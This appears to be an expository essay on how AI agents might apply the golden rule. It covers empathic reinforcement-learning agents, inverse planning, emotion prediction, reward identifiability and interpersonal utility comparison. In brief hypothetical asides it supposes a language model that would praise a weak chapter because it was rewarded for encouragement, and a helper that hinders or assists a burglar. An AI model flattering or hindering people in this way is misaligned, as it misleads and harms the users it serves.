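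Senadeera and colleagues tested EMOTE in four grid games, combining it with their earlier Sympathy framework, which trains an agent on a mixture of its own reward and the other agent's inferred reward. A selfishness weight, which depends on both agents' action values, sets the balance between the two. In two of the games, the learning agent can press a button to open a door for the other agent, but it loses a point and gains nothing by doing so. With EMOTE, it often opened the door and still won most of its games. In the other two games, the learning agent earns points by harming the other agent. It caused harm less often with EMOTE than with the earlier version of Sympathy or when it considered only its own reward.

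In the harming games, the state of the button determines which agent can harm the other. When the other agent could harm the learning agent, EMOTE tended to redraw the scene so that the learning agent could harm the other, and vice versa. It had learned from the other agent's behaviour that being in danger is much the same for both. Versions in which the researchers programmed this swap by hand did even less harm, so EMOTE had not learned it perfectly.

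The redrawn scenes are easy to inspect, and some of them are wrong. In one door game, a button is in front of a door that has one of the other agent's pellets behind it. The other agent cannot use the button but walks towards the door, and EMOTE sometimes redrew the button as a pellet, because it is hard to infer a goal from movement alone. EMOTE needs a record of what the other agent saw and did, a separate Imagination Network for each agent it models, and a learning agent that values something corresponding to what the other cares about. Someone who had never enjoyed any food could not understand another person's enjoyment of liquorice by thinking of chocolate. EMOTE also assumes that the two agents value these corresponding things about equally, which the other agent's behaviour cannot confirm.

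### Considering many possible wants

In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the machine evaluates the other's situation by generating many tasks with random rewards and estimating how well someone in the other's position could do at each. It doesn't use its own preferences or try to discover the other's.

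Suppose each imagined task assigns every square of a grid a random reward between 0 and 1. A person who cannot leave her square gets that square's reward, which averages 0.5. If she can reach ten squares, she can go to the best one, where the reward averages 0.91. Freeing her would therefore help her for almost any set of wants, and the machine can calculate this without knowing hers.

The machine learns a table of action values, Qᵢ, for each of N imagined tasks as it moves around. To decide how an action a would affect the other person, it compares the action with doing nothing, using those tables from her position:

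benefit to her = (1/N) × Σ [Qᵢ(her situation, a) − Qᵢ(her situation, nothing)].

A similar calculation from the machine's own position gives a penalty for side effects that counts only losses. The machine then trains on its task reward, minus the weighted penalty, plus the weighted benefit to the other.

The tests come from a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. On a grid of 7 by 5 squares, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 with every step. It can smash vats next to it, but earns nothing for rescuing anyone. These are the shares of episodes in which it rescued the trapped person, averaged over the last 100 episodes of training:

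| Where the trapped person is | Task reward only | With side-effect penalty | With benefit to the other | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the direct route | 98.7% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Close to the direct route | 0.3% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| Off to one side | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Off the route, next to an empty vat | 3.5% | 0% | 100% | 99.7% |

The 98.7% figure shows the risk of judging motives from behaviour, because that agent was taking a short cut and the vat with the person inside was in its way. In the last row, the hardest test, smashing the occupied vat from the nearest side would also break the empty one. The agent with both additions walked further to approach from another side, rescued the person, and left the empty vat intact.

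Penalising side effects alone taught the agent not to break anything, so it was no help to the trapped person. But when nobody was trapped, an agent without the penalty sometimes smashed vats to save time.

Tong and colleagues also tried Empathic DQN on these grids. It rescued people who were near the shortest route but did poorly when a rescue required a detour. They think this is because it judges the other's position by the agent's own task, an assumption their random rewards avoid.

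Their method instead assumes that the agent can experience what the other person experiences. An agent that steps into a vat cannot get out until the episode ends, and Tong and colleagues designed the vats this way so that the agent could share the trapped person's experience. Its tables of action values therefore already included the reward lost by being stuck in a vat. A robot that cannot drown or go hungry would have no such experience to draw on.

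Imagined tasks also measure only how much someone is able to do. The robot cannot use them to work out whether a guest would prefer cherry pie or chocolate cake, since neither leaves the guest with more options. A resident taking a bath might look to the robot a lot like a person stuck in a vat. Unless it can find out that she chose to be there and can get out when she likes, it might try to rescue her.

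### Taking on the other's goals

Other-standards reversal needs an estimate of what the other person wants. Once the machine has one, from inverse planning for example, it does not have to imagine trading places at all. It can add her inferred reward directly to its own. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, give a helper the reward

R(helper) = ρ × E[R(other)] − cost of the helper's action,

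where E means the expected value, given the helper's model of the other's plans, and ρ says how much the helper cares about the other relative to its own effort. If ρ is negative, the same formula describes someone who hinders.

In the hallway, suppose the robot thinks there is a probability p that the person would rather it pushed past. The treatment she prefers is worth 9 to her and the other is worth 0. Going round is worth −2 to the robot. With ρ = 1, the expected value of pushing past is 9p and that of going round is 9(1 − p) − 2, so the robot pushes past if p is above 0.39. If it has seen her flinch whenever something comes up behind her, and p is now 0.9, pushing past is worth 8.1 and going round is worth −1.1. The robot therefore pushes past, avoiding the mistake made by the own-standards swap.

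When ρ = −1 and the robot's knowledge of what she wants is unchanged, pushing past is worth −8.1 and going round is worth −2.9. The robot therefore goes round in order to frighten her.

Ullman and colleagues wrote this formula to explain how people recognise help, not to build a helper. Twenty adults watched animations in which a small agent tried to reach a flower or a tree, while a larger one could push it along or move a boulder. They judged whether the larger agent wanted the flower, wanted the tree, or was helping or hindering the small one. An inverse-planning model that used the formula correlated with their judgements at 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering. For a model that used ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.66. The cue-based model was slightly better at recognising that the larger agent wanted the flower or the tree,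 but often could not distinguish helping from hindering.

People also saw a clear sign of helping when, in one animation, the larger agent gave the small one a single push towards a flower it had nearly reached. The model did not infer help, because the small agent would soon have got there anyway and the push took effort. Ullman and colleagues also note that people often help with goals that are unlikely to be achieved, whereas the helper in their model acts only if there is some chance of a worthwhile reward.

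The formula has no counterpart to Gensler's question of what one would consent to. If a helper with a high ρ infers that a burglar is looking for the silver, it will show him where it is. A judge who sends a murderer to prison understands what the murderer wants but does not adopt his goal. Someone has to decide whose goals the machine should adopt, and which ones.

Later models of moral learning are meant to get part of the answer from other people. One, presented in *Learning a Commonsense Moral Theory* (2017) by Max Kleiman-Weiner, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, combines a recursive calculation of utility, hierarchical Bayesian inference and learning by value alignment, according to *Digital me ontology and ethics* (2020). The calculation is recursive because one person's utility can include a share of another's, which may include a share of a third person's. The learner watches how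 people trade off their own interests against those of relatives, friends and strangers, infers the weights they put on each, and moves its own weights towards those of people it values.

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and Abeliuk, 2018) extended this approach to dilemmas with two options. The model gives each person a set of weights on abstract features of a dilemma, and assumes that members of a group have similar weights. The group's shared weights represent its norms.

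In these models, the machine learns how much weight to give other people's interests, whereas in Empathic DQN a designer sets that weight. A learned weight isn't necessarily a good one, because a machine that learns from people who care little about strangers will learn to give strangers' interests little weight.

### How much weight should the other get?

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) tests separately what prediction and concern contribute. Its agents played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing.

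Pairs of selfish agents never both cooperated, whether or not they had learned to predict each other. When the agents gave their own payoff a weight of 0.4 and their partner's a weight of 0.6, they both cooperated in 95% of rounds.

But an agent with the same weight of 0.6 also went on cooperating with a selfish partner, and earned about 5 points less than that partner in every round. The reason is in the arithmetic. If an agent puts a weight of λ on its partner's payoff and expects the partner to cooperate with probability p, then cooperating is better than defecting by

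5λ − p − 1.

At λ = 0.6, the agent's net gain from cooperating rather than defecting is 1 if the partner is certain to cooperate and 2 if the partner is certain to defect. The agent has more reason to cooperate with a defector, because cooperating then gives the partner 4 extra points and the agent loses only 1. With a cooperative partner, the partner gains 3 points and the agent loses 2. Better prediction cannot protect this agent, since it already expects the defection and cooperates anyway.

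Planning ahead can make up for a lower weight if the partner responds to how the agent treats it. Albarracin and colleagues paired an agent with λ = 0.3 with a partner that copied the agent's previous move. The agent cooperated 47% of the time when it considered only the current round, and 95% when it planned two rounds ahead. So part of what looks like concern for a partner may be self-interest with foresight, in which case it would disappear if the partner could no longer reward or punish the agent.

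The agents did not have to find out what their partners wanted, because both players used the same payoff table and each agent's program included it. With a real person, a machine would also have to estimate the payoffs and decide whether one of her points is worth the same as one of its own.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) reaches a similar result in a different way. In its simulation, one agent has food, which it can eat or pass to a hungry partner that cannot reach the food. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and an agent earns reward by reducing its own "drive", which is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3 when it is low.

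An agent that could see its partner's energy rarely passed any food. Yoshida and Man then added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own. If the agent is well fed and the partner is hungry, passing the food lowers the combined drive by about 1.5. It also carries a 10% risk that the agent's own energy will run low, but the expected penalty is only 0.3, so the agent passes the food. If both are hungry, eating lowers the combined drive by about 2.9 and passing lowers it by only half as much, so the agent eats first.

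An agent with this coupling that could not see its partner's energy passed food very often, whether or not the partner needed it. When the agent could also see its partner's energy, it passed food mainly when the partner was hungry. Acting on concern without knowing the partner's needs kept the partner alive here because food was unlimited, but it would be a poor policy in the walnut cake example.

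In another version, the agent could see only an outward expression of its partner's energy, something like a facial expression. It learned to read its own expressions and applied the same reading to its partner's. Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same way of turning energy into expressions, so this worked for the same reason as the battery swap.

### Beyond the grid

Empathic DQN, EMOTE and the vat-smashing agents all ran on small simulated grids. The prisoner's dilemma has only two moves, and the largest of Yoshida and Man's worlds is a flat field with two agents. But Bussmann and colleagues mention a physical wheeled robot, built by Alan Winfield and colleagues in 2014, that could stop another robot, standing in for a person, from harming itself. Its designers gave it a version of Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm. Albarracin and colleagues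 describe another system close to practical robotics, which Matsumura and colleagues presented in 2024. It lets a moving robot simulate another agent's perspective and choose actions that make things easier for that agent, mainly to improve coordination and keep a safe distance.

Some robots that simply adopt a person's inferred goal have also run outside simulation. The cooking robots of Ghose and colleagues worked in a real kitchen, though only in a handful of trials. But a cooking robot does not need a selfishness weight, because it has no competing interest of its own and its designers had already decided that it should help.

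A conversation might be an easier place to try the swap than a kitchen, since a machine does not need any geometry to take the other speaker's position. Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, proposes a way for a language model to do it:

1. The model writes a reply.
2. The program exchanges the names on the messages, so that the model is now in the position of the person who receives the reply.
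3. The model predicts how that person would respond and how much reward they would get.
4. Training adjusts the model to write replies that score well on this predicted reward.

Hewson has not tested the proposal and says it would not work with existing model architectures. The proposal also assumes that other people's rewards resemble the model's own, and does not specify how the model would infer rewards that differ. Exchanging the names indicates whose turn it is to speak, but not what that person would like to hear. If earlier training had rewarded the model for encouragement, it would probably predict that a novelist asking about a weak first chapter would be happiest with praise, even if she wanted blunt criticism.

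## How an act would feel to the other, and how much it matters to them

Designers fit most of these models to what actors do, but applying the golden rule requires knowing how a person would feel about being treated in a certain way. A robot might correctly predict that the resident will look for her glasses on the table, then under the newspaper, and finally in the drawer. Its predictions would be just as accurate whether she was mildly annoyed or panicking about her memory. To know how an act would feel to her, the robot also has to model her emotions.

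### From beliefs and wants to feelings

According to appraisal theories in psychology, how people feel about an event depends on how they evaluate it, given what they wanted and expected. Inverse planning already estimates what people want and expect, so *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) used it to predict emotions on *Golden Balls*, a British television game show.

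Two players, say Arthur and Bella, promise each other in front of an audience that they will share a jackpot of $100,000. Each then secretly chooses to split or steal. If both split, they get half each. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The model predicts a player's emotions in three stages:

1. From the player's choice, it infers how much he cares about money, about ending up behind the other player, about ending up unfairly ahead, and about what the audience will think of his motives. It also infers what he expected the other player to do.
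2. It compares the result with what he wanted and expected, and with what would have happened if either player had chosen differently.
3. It converts these comparisons into a strength for each of 20 emotions, using weights it has learned from people's predictions.

Suppose Arthur splits, 80% sure that Bella will too, so he expects $40,000 on average. If Bella steals, he gets nothing, which is $40,000 less than he expected and $50,000 less than if she had split. (The model uses a logarithmic scale for money.) He would also have got nothing by stealing, so he has no financial reason to regret splitting. Both the model and human observers predicted more envy for a player in Arthur's position, and more regret for a player who had also stolen.

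Houlihan and colleagues fitted the model's weights to the predictions of 554 people, then tested it on predictions by another 1,512 people about 20 players, each with a photograph and a short description such as "Software engineer at Google". The table shows the concordance correlation between these people's predictions and those of three versions of the model. It is 1 only if the predictions match in size as well as in order. The last column covers how each player's emotions would differ from those of a player without a description.

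| Version of the model | All predictions | Differences between players |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.854 | 0.439 |
| Learns nothing from the player's choice | 0.762 | 0.089 |
| Considers only money | 0.663 | 0.116 |

The money-only version could not account for envy, guilt or gratitude, and it predicted joy poorly. People expected a player who split and took half the jackpot to be about as happy as one who stole and took all of it.

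The last column matters more than the first for the golden rule, because the recipient is a particular person. The full model's 0.439 is modest, but the observers themselves often disagreed about how to adjust for a player's job.

A considerate robot would need to predict how an act would make someone feel before doing it. *Intervening on Emotions by Planning Over a Theory of Mind* (Chen, Houlihan and colleagues, 2024) used the same model to choose what to change in a game so that a player would feel more of a given emotion, such as joy, embarrassment or devastation. The model simulates each possible change and chooses among them by the Boltzmann rule, using the expected strength of the emotion in place of the action value. When 300 people did the same task, their choices correlated at 0.86 with the model's and at 0.46 with those of the money-only version.

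How an act feels also depends on who does it. A resident who would laugh if her sister hid her glasses might not laugh if a robot did. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) extends inverse planning to the expectations two people share. Its model combines a language model with probabilistic reasoning, and infers these expectations the same way it infers desires and beliefs.

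### What observers predict and what people report

Houlihan and colleagues wanted to model how people think emotions work, so they compared the model with observers and did not test whether either was right about the players' feelings.

Tests of language models often have the same limit. For *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (2024), Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues generated 1,280 questions about stories. In one story, Amy wants to go to a state college but gets into only the private one her parents prefer. On one set of stories, people choosing from four options picked the same emotion as the majority 64% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, did so 62% of the time. So the model was about as good as a typical person at guessing what most people would say Amy feels.

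*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) presents a newer benchmark with 62 categories of emotion. In one question, an 18-year-old comes home to find that her brother has accidentally shown his classmates a video of her at ten, performing a "princess show" in a bedsheet. The model has to predict her reaction from the situation alone.

Agreement is much lower when researchers ask real people what they felt. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 social media users supplied 729 of their own posts and marked the emotions in each. Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. Against the writers' own labels, the models had an average F1 score of 0.40. People of the same age group, gender and race as the writer scored 0.32, and people who differed in at least two of these scored 0.28. The models date from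 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better, but a short post may not contain enough information to show what its writer felt.

Models also predict people's feelings poorly from their voices. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on listeners' ratings of podcasts and tested them on monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings straight afterwards. The concordance between the models' predictions and the speakers' ratings was mostly around 0.3 for how positive the speakers felt and close to zero for how calm or excited they felt. Human listeners' ratings agreed with the speakers' own about as poorly.

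The models did much better when the subject was important to the speaker. One language model's concordance on positive and negative feeling reached 0.8 for the most personal monologues, while the models were near zero for the least personal ones. This is encouraging because a considerate machine most needs to be right about what matters to people. But the same language model had judged which monologues were personal, and the researchers only spot-checked its judgements.

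### How strongly does she want it?

What someone feels about losing a thing depends partly on how much she wanted it, and her behaviour is a poor guide to this. Under the Boltzmann rule, only the product of β and the rewards affects what an actor does. Suppose two residents choose every evening between a chair by the window and a chair by the fire. One is careful and slightly prefers the window, so β is 2 and the window is worth 1 more to her than the fire. The other is careless and strongly prefers the window, so β is 0.5 and the window is worth 4 more. The product is 2 for both, and each of them chooses the window with probability

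exp(2) / (exp(2) + 1) = 0.88.

Suppose the household would gain 3, on the same scale, by putting the robot's charging station where the window chair stands. The robot should move the careful resident's chair but not the careless resident's. If it assumes β is 1 for everyone, it will infer a preference of 2 in both cases and move both chairs. Watching the residents for another year would only make it more certain of the 0.88.

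In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) study this ambiguity in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. They prove that an observer can recover both the rewards and the players' reliability if it already knows the overall size of the rewards, the players do not act completely at random, and their behaviour distinguishes the different things they might care about. If the observer assumes a size five times too large, its estimates of the rewards are also five times too large, but their proportions are still right. An observer could therefore learn that someone minds noise twice as much as clutter without knowing how much she minds either.

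For many purposes, it is enough to know the relative strengths of a person's preferences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that inferred people's route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its recommendations by 16% to 24%. To recommend a route, the program only has to compare options for the same traveller, so the overall strength of her preferences makes no difference. It would matter if the program had to weigh a longer journey for her against a shorter one for someone else.

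Behaviour can also leave open which part of an activity someone enjoys. Every morning, the resident walks to the garden and sits there until lunch. Sitting there may be worth 5 to her and the walk nothing, or the reverse. The total is 5 in either case, so she would behave the same way. But if the robot takes her there in a wheelchair to save her the effort, she gets the full 5 in the first case and nothing in the second.

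In general, an actor's behaviour does not change if its reward r becomes

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where Φ gives each state any number one likes and γ discounts later rewards. In the example, γ is 1, and Φ is 5 in the garden and 0 elsewhere. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even if an observer knows how the world works and how the actor discounts the future, behaviour alone can identify the reward only up to changes of this kind. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general settings, including continuous states and actions.

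Researchers usually pick one of the equivalent rewards by convention, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does. This makes the calculation possible, but it gives the robot no information about whether the resident likes the walk.

In some games, nobody can recover a player's exact reward, so *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for one that would lead to roughly the same responses to the other player's moves. Even this is impossible in some cases. Where it is possible, the approximate reward helps predict how someone will respond to a move, but it doesn't necessarily show how much the move hurt her.

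### Bad planning or strange wants?

These problems arise even when the observer knows how the actor turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when it does not. They describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Suppose the resident waters her plants every morning. Each of these explanations fits:

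- She wants healthy plants and plans fairly sensibly.
- She wants dead plants and plans as badly as the first resident plans well.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- She finds each thing she does rewarding in itself and never looks ahead.

Once specified in detail, all four explanations can match everything she does in every situation, so watching her longer cannot show which is right. Without further assumptions, a helper cannot rule out a reward function under which its own plan is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

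When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. The third explanation requires little more than a description of what she does. The second is hardly longer than the first, since it only reverses the reward and the planner. A robot therefore cannot use simplicity to decide whether to help her keep the plants alive or kill them.

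They also argue that the true explanation is probably longer than the empty ones, because it has to include every bias and its strength, and these are oddly specific. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This is a conjecture, but the problem of the reversed explanation does not depend on it.

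Yet people constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Inverse planning also builds in such assumptions. A Boltzmann rule with a positive β excludes the second and third explanations, and a short list of plausible goals excludes the fourth. Relying on these assumptions is reasonable as long as they are roughly true, but they did not come from watching the resident, and watching her may not reveal that they are wrong.

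Observing different kinds of behaviour can let a machine infer more about what someone wants from a weak assumption. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand that only one unlikely hand would beat, and she calls Bob's confident bet. She may want to win and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his confidence means he has the better hand. If she plays another round in which she knows Bob's cards, her choice will show which she wants, provided she is at least roughly rational. Her expression when Bob wins would be further evidence, assuming that people don't usually smile at outcomes they hate.

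A robot could judge how careful each resident is about chairs by whether she pays her bills on time, if it assumes she is equally careful about both.

Or it could ask how much she would mind losing the window seat. This may well be the best solution, since one question could reveal a difference between the two residents that a year of watching could not. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. It is still worth asking, carefully and perhaps more than once. Comparing the answers is harder. If one resident rates her attachment to the seat at 7 out of 10 and her neighbour rates hers at 5, the neighbour might still miss it more.

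### Putting two people on one scale

Suppose an act would gain the agent 6 and cost the recipient 4. The total is 6 − 4 = 2, so the act seems worthwhile. If the recipient's numbers are doubled, her loss is 8, the total is −2, and the agent should not act. Doubling her numbers doesn't change how she ranks outcomes or gambles, so her preferences alone don't determine which total is right. Hare's argument needed a way to choose the scale, and so does Empathic DQN, because a selfishness weight of 0.5 treats two parties equally only if their units are equal.

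In 1953, the economist John Harsanyi suggested an answer that closely resembles other-standards reversal. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (Adler, 2014) explains that Harsanyi's spectator ranks possible lives by imagining being the people who would live them. These rankings are called extended preferences because they cover who one would be and what one would want, as well as what would happen.

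Gambles can turn such a ranking into numbers. Suppose a perfect day is worth 1 and a dreadful day 0. The spectator imagines being the resident, with her eyesight and her worries, and judges a day with the glasses on the table to be as good as a 70% chance of a perfect day and a 30% chance of a dreadful one. With the glasses in the drawer, the day is only as good as a 62% chance of a perfect day and a 38% chance of a dreadful one, so the resident loses 0.08. The spectator then imagines being someone else in the house who wants the table clear. If clearing it raises that person's day from 0.54 to 0.60, the gain is only 0.06, so the glasses should stay on the table.

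But another spectator might give different numbers. Some have argued that all spectators must agree if the description of each life includes whatever shaped that person's preferences. The philosopher John Broome replies that this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about. A spectator who grew up in a very tidy house may dread disorder. Adding the resident's upbringing to the description changes what the spectator is ranking, but her own upbringing still affects how she ranks it.

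Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, think that extended preferences make more sense than critics have supposed but are still not a promising basis for comparing people's well-being. Combining the preferences of many spectators raises another difficulty. Greaves and Lederman (2017), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, relate it to Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. They recommend giving up Arrow's condition that the verdict on two options should depend only on how people rank those two.

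A simpler method is to give everyone's scale the same range. Under the zero-one rule, each person's best possible outcome counts as 1 and their worst as 0. If the agent's scale runs from 0 to 60, a gain of 6 becomes 0.1. If the recipient's runs from 0 to 20, a loss of 4 becomes 0.2, so the agent should not act. Doubling all the recipient's numbers no longer matters, because a loss of 8 on a scale from 0 to 40 is also 0.2.

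The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that this rule is the only correct way to compare how well two people's preferences are satisfied. He also thought the rule was unfair, and took that as a reason not to equate well-being with getting what one prefers. Weintraub rejects his argument that no other comparison is possible in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. An online summary of Hausman's paper, *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, notes that the rule works only if people's scales have a top and a bottom.

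The rule treats the gap between best and worst outcomes as the same size for each person, which is unfair if one person feels everything intensely and another is fairly content whatever happens. It would be much more unfair if one of the parties were a robot. The worst possible outcome for a cleaning robot might be a filthy floor, and the rule would give the difference between a filthy floor and a spotless one the same weight as the difference between the worst and best lives the resident could have.

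Exact comparisons may not always be necessary. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) proposes a model in which only some comparisons between people have an answer. Suppose the robot is confident only that the recipient's numbers should be multiplied by something between 0.5 and 3. Her loss of 4 then counts as between 2 and 12. A gain of 1 does not justify the act and a gain of 15 does, whatever the exact multiplier. With a gain of 6 the answer is unclear, and the robot would do better to ask her or leave things as they are.

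### Recipients who reveal little by acting

Someone who cannot move has only one available action, lying still. The Boltzmann rule gives that action a probability of exp(βQ) / exp(βQ) = 1, whatever she wants. By Bayes' rule, seeing her lie still therefore doesn't change the probability of any possible want. An observer cannot learn from her actions whether she is in pain, however long they watch.

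An infant can move but has little control over the result. An actor whose β is 0 behaves randomly however strong its wants are, and so does an actor with no wants. This is why Virk and colleagues have to exclude completely random behaviour from their theorem. A robot should therefore not treat an infant's aimless movement as a sign that the infant doesn't care what happens.

When actions are uninformative, the observer has to rely on its prior. The version of the *Golden Balls* model that learned nothing from players' choices gives some idea of how this limits prediction. Its predictions were still fairly good overall, but it could hardly distinguish one player from another. Similarly, a care robot might correctly predict what most paralysed patients dislike but fail to predict that a particular patient hates having the radio on.

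Other evidence can help. A paralysed person who can still move her eyes may be able to answer yes or no, and her family may know how she feels about the radio. Crying doesn't reveal whether an infant is hungry or cold, but a carer can offer milk and see whether the crying stops. Such interpretations are hard to check. The adults had rated their own feelings, so researchers could tell that listeners misjudged them, but an infant can't give such ratings.

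Many animals act freely, so their choices reveal more about which things they prefer to others. If a hen will push open a door weighted with two kilograms to reach a nest, but with only one kilogram to reach extra food, it probably wants the nest more. The weights do not show how its wish for a nest compares with a farmer's wish to save money on nests. To compare them, Harsanyi's spectator would have to imagine being a hen, which is as hard as imagining being Schwitzgebel's show poodle. The zero-one rule gives an answer only by assuming that the gap between a hen's best and worst lives is as large as the gap between a person's. Approximate comparisons would leave many such questions open, but they would be enough to decide that a robot lawnmower should stop for a few seconds to avoid injuring a hedgehog.
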